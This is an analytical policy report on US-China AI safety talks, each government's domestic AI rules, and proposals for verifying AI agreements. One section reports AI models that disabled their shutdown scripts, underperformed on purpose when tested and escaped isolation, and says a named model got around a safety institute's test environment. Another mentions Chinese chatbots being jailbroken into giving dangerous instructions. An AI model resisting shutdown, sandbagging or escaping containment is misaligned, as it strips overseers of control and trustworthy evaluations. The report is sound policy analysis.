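| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | No second round followed Geneva | China suspended nuclear talks, but the leaders met that November |
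| New American president, January 2025 | Lapsed | Continued |
| Trade war, spring 2025 | Already inactive | Badly strained, then repaired by a deal that autumn |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Revived | The leaders added AI to their May agenda |
| Nvidia spying allegations, November 2026 | November round unreported | The leaders met and praised each other |
| New chip restrictions, 16 November 2026 | November round unreported | The leaders met three days later |

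The only shock that clearly helped the talks was a technical one, the arrival of a model that frightened both governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one expert similarly described the new institutions as a way to address vulnerabilities that both countries share. This suggests that interest in the talks could fade if the next few models seem less alarming.

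The leaders' meetings clearly survived the events of November 2026, but it is much less clear that the AI dialogue did. If the round was cancelled because of the chip restrictions, the talks failed their first test after the agreement was signed, but officials may instead have run out of time. Some experts had warned that tighter controls could endanger the dialogue by antagonising China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The Shenzhen summit is some evidence against the broader version of this warning, because Xi did not cancel the meeting or, as far as his published remarks show, withdraw his support for AI talks.

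But Xi had other reasons not to cancel. China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and a public break with the United States would have spoiled the occasion. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published four days before the new restrictions, supported the dialogue but called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while limiting technology exports. Beijing seems to have kept talking while complaining about the controls.

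### Why continuity is hard to interpret

Continued cooperation can be misleading when it requires little of a government, as it was with Soviet membership of the Biological Weapons Convention. The official AI talks so far have required only some officials' time and a few cautious public statements, so a government seeking cover would gladly continue them during a crisis.

A suspension can be equally misleading. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 in protest over Taiwan, and such a protest works only if the other side values the talks. China may have chosen them because Washington wanted them, without changing its view of nuclear risks. A government trying to lull its rival would have been more reluctant to suspend them.

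Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender wants trust-building, a 30% chance that it wants narrow cooperation and a 30% chance that it wants cover. During a dispute about something else, the chance that the sender suspends AI talks is 0.3 if it wants trust-building, 0.4 if it wants narrow cooperation and 0.2 if it wants cover. The receiver's estimate for trust-building stays at 40% whether or not the sender suspends the talks, but its estimate for cover falls to 20% if they are suspended and rises to 34% if they continue. These numbers are illustrative and could be wrong in either direction, but there is no general reason to treat continued talks as reassuring when talks demand little of the sender.

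The result changes if the talks require each side to give up something valuable. Suppose each side must promptly report its own serious accidents, even when a report would embarrass it or reveal a weakness in its best model. A sender seeking cover might then continue the talks through a crisis with probability 0.2, while the probabilities stay at 0.7 for trust-building and 0.6 for narrow cooperation. Continuing would raise confidence in trust-building to 54% and cut cover to 12%. Narrow cooperation would also rise, to about 35%, much as in the earlier hotline example.

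Continuity may also depend too much on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The 2025 lapse shows what can happen when a president leaves office. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the working-level and military contacts agreed in September as an effort to make stability more durable. The AI dialogue will be better evidence of durability if named officials keep running it after the presidents lose interest or leave.

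### Testing the narrow reading against Bessent's account

Judging by Bessent's public account, the American side of these talks looks much like narrow cooperation. In May he spoke of keeping models from nonstate actors. In November he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. After Shenzhen he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

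Statements like these are easy to make, and Bessent had reason to sound tough before an American audience. Still, a government using the dialogue to make Beijing relax would probably not announce that it intended to stay ahead, or tighten chip controls three days before a summit. So Washington is probably not using the talks to lower China's guard. It could still be using them to improve its reputation, since holding them would make it look responsible whether or not it ever staffed the channel.

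One of Bessent's remarks does not fit well with the narrow reading, that the talks are only about accidents. In May he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". Talks only about accidents should not depend on which country is ahead, because an accident warning is useful to either one, and the country that is behind might need it more.

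Bessent may have meant that China would not bother to talk if it were ahead, or he may have been reassuring Americans who saw talks as a sign of weakness. Either meaning is compatible with narrow cooperation. But a suspicious Chinese official could conclude that Washington sees the talks as a way to manage a rival it is beating, and would abandon them if it lost its lead. The official might also worry about what Washington would do if its lead grew much larger. Both worries are examples of the power-shift problem, which Bessent's remark made worse by publicly tying American cooperation to the balance of power.

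Observers can also test the narrow reading. A government that fears accidents should want to decide quickly what counts as an incident, who answers the phone and what that person does next. Ten weeks after the September agreement, none of this was public. Some of it may be secret, and ten weeks is not long for two governments that took four months to arrange a first meeting. If nothing has been settled by the middle of 2027, observers should begin to doubt that either side is very worried about accidents.

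Bessent's remarks are not evidence about China's motives. China wants chip controls loosened, which would give a government seeking cover an obvious reason to offer talks. But China is probably not holding AI talks just to get more of the chips already on offer, because it discourages its companies from buying them. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted after the May summit that Chinese firms had reportedly received no H200 chips, even though Washington had licensed some sales, because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases. In November Bessent said there were still few Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing may still want the better chips that remain banned.

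### Scoring both governments

The table scores each government on what it had publicly done by early December 2026.

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments made | The dialogue and channel, human control of nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in major military operations: weak | The dialogue and channel, human control of nuclear weapons and a general call for human control of AI: weak |
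| Costs accepted | Almost none on AI, while chip controls grew tighter: uninformative | Accepted talks that excluded chip controls and kept supporting them as the controls tightened: mildly reassuring |
| Access granted | None, though it expects to exchange testing practices: uninformative | None: uninformative |

China scores slightly better on costs because the terms of the talks favoured the United States. The difference partly reflects the countries' positions. The United States had chip controls to keep off the agenda, while China had no comparable restriction on American AI, although its rare earth controls gave it some leverage over trade. Refusing to talk would also have hurt China by making it look indifferent to AI accidents while it hosted a summit.

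The American score on costs reflects the tightening of chip controls, which suggests that Washington is unwilling, for now, to give up an advantage to reassure Beijing. That is consistent with narrow cooperation and is evidence against trust-building. It does not show that Washington was insincere about accidents, because Washington had openly kept the controls out of the talks.

Neither government let the other inspect anything. Even exchanging testing practices would mostly involve describing methods. A sincere laboratory in either country could explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without letting anyone confirm that it had run the check. The military memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible, would not by itself give either side access to the other's AI systems.

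### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their main remaining business appears to be trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. No AI agenda appears to have been published. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would more likely come in the leaders' meeting than in the summit's joint statement.

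In 1989, American analysts listed in advance which Soviet actions would change their minds, and observers could do the same for Miami. If both governments published the same sentence about humans and military AI, the doubt about Shenzhen would be settled, but this would reveal little about restraint. Naming the officials who run the incident channel and defining an incident would make narrow cooperation more likely. If both governments also agreed to report their own failures within a fixed time and answer each other's questions, continuing the talks through the next crisis would finally require each of them to give something up.

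## What each government says and does at home

What a government tells its own officials and companies might be better evidence of its intentions than its summit statements. Diplomats write those statements for a rival to read, whereas officials and companies may act on what they are told. Suppose Beijing ordered its AI companies to check every new model for signs that it could escape control, but only to impress Washington. Either the companies would do the work and lose time, or officials would have to tell dozens of them to ignore the order and hope that nobody talked.

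This advantage shrinks if the government knows that foreigners read its domestic documents. Suppose a sincere government would warn its own officials about runaway AI with probability 0.8. An insincere one would do so with probability 0.2 if it expected no foreign readers, but 0.7 if it expected a translation within days. The warning would raise an observer's confidence in the government's sincerity from 40% to 73% if the government expected no foreign readers, but only to 43% if it expected a translation. A state can also tell the same false story at home and abroad, as Soviet officials did when they blamed infected meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

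Binding rules are harder to fake than warnings because companies have to spend money obeying them. But strict rules at home mainly show that a government wants to control its own AI. A government trying to win the AI race could want that too, just as an air force inspects its own planes to make sure they work.

Conflicting messages from a government are also ambiguous evidence, because its agencies may disagree. Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. That same month, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were considering export controls on the country's most advanced models. Laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models openly, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field reports from the conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). These accounts could conflict without any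 attempt to deceive Washington, since the laboratories may not have known about the proposed controls, officials may have been arguing about them, or the controls may have been narrower than they sounded.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and regulators apply it both to a model that escapes its developers' control and to a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan. A Chinese official who promises AI safety could therefore mean reducing catastrophic risk when speaking abroad and maintaining political control when speaking at home.

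### What Chinese leaders tell their own officials

At a meeting in July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and listed AI safety alongside public safety problems such as pandemics. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

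Xi gave almost the same list in Shanghai in July 2026 and said that AI must always remain under human control. Chinese officials already had the list fifteen months before he presented it at an international conference, which is some evidence that he did not invent it for foreigners. The wording appeared again that September in a national safety framework, but this adds little evidence because officials tend to copy their leaders' phrases.

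It is less clear what Xi meant by control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. But she noted that Chinese policy has long used "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to define human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggested that Beijing also has a commercial motive, because Chinese models are now close to the best in the world and it has more to gain by showing foreign customers that it shares their worries.

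TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has published a version of the safety framework every September since 2024. The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

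TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might move beyond human control. Western safety researchers have similar worries. But TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and it lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks. An American reader could see the list of risks as sincere technical work that includes a complaint about export controls, or as mainly a way to make that complaint.

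Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before a major United Nations meeting, rather than waiting to present it there. TC260 had also begun turning the 2024 version into technical standards within four months. However, the 2025 version's official English translation and its reference to China's diplomatic initiative on AI suggest a foreign audience too. The 2026 version came out at the same domestic event, again with a full English text, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

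Chinese experts gave different readers different reasons to welcome the 2025 framework. Writing in Chinese, the law professor Hong Yanqing said it had brought existential risks into policy. An expert told China Daily (2025), in English, that such measures showed China's willingness to cooperate. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, found a more commercial aim in an expert commentary that accompanied the framework: to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. This argument need not be cynical, since someone who sincerely wanted safety rules might use it to win over officials who care mostly about growth.

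### The rules that Chinese companies must obey

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Companies must file a model with the CAC before launching it to the Chinese public, and a standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to test it. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, according to the China Media Project. The standard covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list.

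Enforcement follows the same priorities. In April 2026 the CAC told local authorities to act against three popular apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Mills (2026) reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the companies were warned and ordered to correct the problem. An amended cybersecurity law has also raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. Since July, companies that offer AI companions have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine and have been barred from selling virtual romantic relationships to minors.

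These cases show that China will discipline its own AI companies, including popular ones. They are weak evidence that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, because a government that dismissed the idea of runaway AI would still want fake videos labeled.

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking bad behaviour. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. The guidelines also aim for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. A recall would be expensive for a company, so ordering one would be good evidence of official concern, but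 the power to do so is weak evidence until regulators use it.

China is drafting more standards. TC260 has proposed eight on agents, mostly about practical problems such as data leaks, though Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes some measures that would limit how independently agents can act. Another draft would sort AI applications into five levels of risk, from low to "extraordinarily major", according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. In August a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

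None of this is yet a binding rule that would stop a Chinese laboratory from training or releasing a model because it might escape control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to pass new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through TC260's documents. In July 2026, Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

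In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the testing environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. If Beijing publicly ordered Moonshot to fix or withdraw the model, that would be far more persuasive evidence that it takes AI safety seriously than a fourth edition of the framework.

### Company promises

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024, organised by an industry alliance under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the commitments closely resembled, sometimes word for word, the pledges that mostly Western developers had made in Seoul in May 2024. In both, companies promised to attack their models in search of severe threats and to be open about what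 the models can do.

But the Chinese companies left out the central part of the Seoul pledge, in which developers promised to set limits on dangerous abilities and say what they would do if a model crossed them. Singer suggests such limits may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it welcomed AI. The omission matters because a company can keep a promise to test its models and still race ahead, which is harder if it has also promised to stop at a certain point.

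The companies may also have meant something different by safety. Ten of the seventeen helped develop the standard with the 2,000 test questions, according to the China Media Project, so they knew which risks the state prioritized.

The ministry's involvement could make the pledge more important than it looks. The same alliance drew up a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the signs of follow-through so far are poor. DeepSeek was absent when companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Compliance was also uneven elsewhere, so the poor record may have more to do with the pledges being voluntary than with China.

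When Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to people at Chinese laboratories in July 2026, they generally treated safety as rules to follow, and loss of control was hardly a priority. Several said that American chip restrictions made safety worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut testing first. Companies that want the chips have a reason to make this argument, but it is also plausible.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more than it was required to do. In 2025 it published a detailed plan for managing severe risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Its researchers used software from the British government's AI safety institute. The plan and tests took real work, and foreign experts could compare the methods with their own.

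### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's official counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes appeared in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists eight founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA):

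- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

Singer and two co-authors studied the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association itself did not, and it showed few signs of taking on a regulatory role at home. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year.

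The organization's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners without challenging the domestic emphasis on growth. The organization's website existed only in English.

An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the association. Its role seems to have changed little since. In July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain and the United States, and the hosts still described the association as a platform for dialogue that represented China. A government seeking cover would welcome such a body because it costs little to run and cannot slow anyone down, but a serious but cautious government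 might also start with one.

The people behind China's AI safety cooperation seem to mean what they say. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if nobody did anything about it. He has signed similar warnings with Western scientists, so his message is the same at home and abroad. But Yao does not decide Chinese policy, and a scientist's honesty proves little about his government's. Soviet doctors, for example, vouched for their government's false claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

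### The argument over China's sincerity

The study by Singer and colleagues is fairly guarded, though they are often cited as optimists. They think the association gives a platform to experts who sincerely fear catastrophe, and that these experts may be influencing Xi. They also think the government supports the association largely because it wants a place in international discussions.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more hopeful. MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected about a dozen statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. For example, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned an audience in Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition", and a Chinese ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to press the stop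 button. The collection is good evidence that China has been saying these things for years. But nearly all the statements had foreigners in the audience, and none is binding on Chinese companies, so we can learn very little from them about whether China says the same things at home.

The China Media Project relies on different material, including technical standards, party documents and its own tests of Chinese chatbots. It argues that Beijing puts political control and national strength first, and that a reputation for safety helps it sell AI abroad. MIRI dates China's willingness to cooperate from a 2017 national AI plan, but the China Media Project notes that the main benefit of AI given in the same plan was greater international status.

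The chatbot tests are the weakest part of the case. Researchers easily got models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give dangerous instructions that safeguards should have blocked, while OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. This shows that the Chinese companies did a poor job, but a government could care about misuse and still fail to make its companies prevent it. The standards are much better evidence because they show what officials chose to demand when companies had to comply.

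*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries. It left out international declarations to focus on what each side was telling people at home. It found at least moderate agreement on every major type of risk it tracked except privacy, though most of the agreement was about everyday problems such as unreliable systems. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024. In January 2025, within hours of taking office, Trump cancelled one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI.

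Much of the disagreement about China comes from mixing different kinds of evidence. Some Chinese scientists are clearly frightened of advanced AI, and China's leaders have begun to sound worried when speaking to their own officials. But those leaders still put growth and political control first, and have not yet made any laboratory give up much to reduce catastrophic risk. Graylin thinks sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that cooperation is pointless. He expects proposals about runaway AI to fail, and has more hope for joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Such cooperation would be narrow, and is close to what Bessent proposed in May.

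### Mixed messages from Washington

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Six days later his treasury secretary proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. A suspicious observer in Beijing would notice that this fits the pattern of cover, because the administration was raising AI risks with its rival after the president had played them down to voters.

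The president's later statements do not fit that pattern. On 29 September he signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A president trying to lull Beijing would hardly have said this to foreign leaders, and his position seems to have varied more from week to week than by audience.

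A receiver can learn little from statements that change this much, whether alarming or reassuring. They are more useful as a warning that American policy depends on a president who may change his mind, as Yeltsin's disagreements with his own officials were a warning about Russia.

Counting how often each government mentions safety would also mislead. The US administration avoids the word, as Siddiqui and colleagues noted, and in 2025 Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Yet it has taken a more drastic step against an American AI laboratory than any China is known to have taken because of AI risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

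Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel because the department treated an AI model as something it could control and treated access to the model as an export. The controls apply where military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the technology. So Washington was willing to hurt a leading American company, apparently to protect an advantage over rivals. To a Chinese official, this would be evidence that the United States can stop a model when it wants to, but not that it would do so for China's safety as well as its own.

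Other federal measures are voluntary. An executive order from June encourages developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but Mills notes that it sets no binding standards. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how this process worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Foreigners therefore have little chance to check whether it is strict.

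The September accord has produced firmer dates. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines are still useful to a rival, because anyone can see in January whether the companies named an auditor.

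Most binding American rules on advanced AI come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules affect what American laboratories do, but they are almost no help in judging the intentions of the federal government, which handles talks with Beijing.

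### Words, acts and costs side by side

| Government | What it says | What it has done at home | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI must always remain under human control | Published three safety frameworks and issued guidelines for agents | Low so far, since the frameworks are not binding and recalls remain a plan |
| China | AI content must follow state rules | Required tests and filing before launch, and disciplined three popular apps | Real for companies, but mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk |
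| China | It wants to work with other countries on AI safety | Backed CnAISDA, which appeared to have no staff or budget of its own | Very low |
| United States | The danger is a hoax, or needs guardrails | Signed a voluntary accord under which six companies will hire auditors | Low for the government and modest for the companies |
| United States | It opposes robust regulation | Made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks | High for Anthropic, but for the sake of keeping an advantage |

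China has said more about AI accidents than it has done about them, while the United States has sometimes done more than its president's words suggest. Anyone who judged the two governments only by their speeches would probably overrate China's safety policy and underrate that of the United States.

Each government says much the same about restraint at home as it does to its rival. A mismatch would expose a government that promised its rival to slow down while telling its own laboratories to speed up, but neither government has made that promise. TC260 tells Chinese officials that innovation comes first, and the state-run Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Bessent tells both Americans and Chinese that the United States must keep its lead. This consistency makes cover somewhat less likely and narrow cooperation somewhat more likely, but it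 gives each side little reason to expect the other to limit its AI development.

If the American standards now being drafted, due on 31 January 2027, required a company to halt a training run that failed a safety test, Beijing would have its first evidence from US domestic policy that Washington might accept a limit. Washington would have similar evidence about Beijing if China's draft grading of AI risks required developers to stop work on a system that reached the top level.

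## Proposals for inspecting AI development

If Washington or Beijing ever accepted a limit on AI training, the other would want to check that it was complying. No rival states have a system for doing this, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI projects are what it claims and follow the rules, and that it isn't running others in secret. A country that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught, so strong checks on declared projects are worth little if secret ones are easy to hide.

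These proposals cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they would not help with every promise. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how that pledge would work. Monitoring large data centres would do little to check it, because a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

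### What inspectors could check

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What secrets it could expose | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing capacity | Where the large clusters are and who owns them | Possible military targets, and how much computing a country could mobilise | Ready, but someone has to check them |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, customers and any military work | Ready for counting chips, but not for the most searching audits |
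| Monitoring of chips | Where chips are and whether they are doing the declared work | The pace of a laboratory's experiments, and possibly its models | Research and pilot systems |
| Checks on model evaluations | What a model can do, and whether the tested model is the one in use | The model or the test questions, if the security fails | Tried between friendly parties, but probably not secure against a rival state |
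| Interviews and whistleblower channels | False declarations and hidden projects | Anything an employee knows | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

The last column covers only technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control AI chips, also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty. These could be at least as hard to overcome as the technical ones.

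A declaration is only a statement, but it gives inspectors specific claims they could prove false, which the visitors to Soviet biological institutes in 1991 lacked. Listing the locations of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspection visits to data centres need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, rates such visits "currently deployable". But they take a lot of staff, and inspectors cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at them.

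A chip could help show where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the same reply from another device.

It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. Under one proposal, a developer records how it trained a model, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on computers that both sides have secured. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. Power meters help show whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. But small errors at each site add up. Suppose a country has 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and inspectors can account for each site's computing only to within 5%. The country could hide the work of 500 chips at every site, or 50,000 in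 all, easily enough for a large project.

Security features inside the chips could give a more exact record, but they have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Separate devices could copy samples of the data passing between chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. The inspected country would also worry that the devices were spying on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the chips are being used, which they would still have to interpret.

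Some of this equipment is starting to appear. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* a pilot system it is building to repeat parts of declared computations. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

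Checks on model evaluations have to protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions, which the developer could train the model to answer if it saw them. In confidential computing, each side encrypts its part, and a protected area of the chip runs the test and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But a rival's intelligence service would have much more reason to attack the hardware than the participants in that pilot did.

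These checks would also give China more new information than they would give the United States. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which makes them easier for outsiders to examine. Chinese testers cannot examine closed American models in the same way.

Interviews and whistleblower channels rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a government could keep a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and that will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person and ask only about agreed subjects. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting its engineers meet American officials in private,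 or an engineer believing it was safe to speak.

Most of the proposals that are ready now give foreigners access to the buildings or the staff. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because this kind of access can often make up for missing technology. However, the least intrusive designs are not yet available to a government deciding whether to accept inspection.

### Why a sincere government might refuse

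The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to convince a rival that a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes them calling this trade-off an "important obstacle to arms control". If any inspection that would reassure the rival would also endanger the inspected state, the two sides may fail to agree even though both would have kept the agreement.

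The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* studies technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be surrounded by valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

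Daley places AI between the two. A training cluster is a large industrial plant that uses a lot of power, but the same chips can serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn where a country's computing supply is weakest and which sites do military work. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might learn in ten years by using better AI to analyse the records it has kept.

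Nuclear inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem by measuring only one thing. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No equivalent exists for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm.

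The trade-off can lead a sincere government to refuse inspection, as a version of the earlier payoff example shows. In this version, being trusted is worth 6 to the government, and an inspection takes staff time worth 1. If a thorough inspection would also leak secrets worth 8, the government would lose 9 in total, so it refuses even though it has nothing forbidden to hide. If a less intrusive design cuts the leak to 2, the total loss is 3 and the government accepts.

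The receiver doesn't know how much the secrets are worth, so it has to work with probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the receiver again starts 40% confident that the rival is sincere.

| Request | Sincere rival accepts | Rival seeking cover accepts | Confidence after acceptance | Confidence after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough inspection | 0.2 | 0.05 | 73% | 36% |
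| Less intrusive design | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% | 16% |

Refusing a thorough inspection is only weak evidence of bad faith, because most sincere governments would refuse it too. Refusing the less intrusive design is much stronger evidence, because the government loses its best excuse, that inspection is too intrusive. Accepting the less intrusive design is slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than accepting a thorough inspection, since a government with something to hide might think it could fool the equipment.

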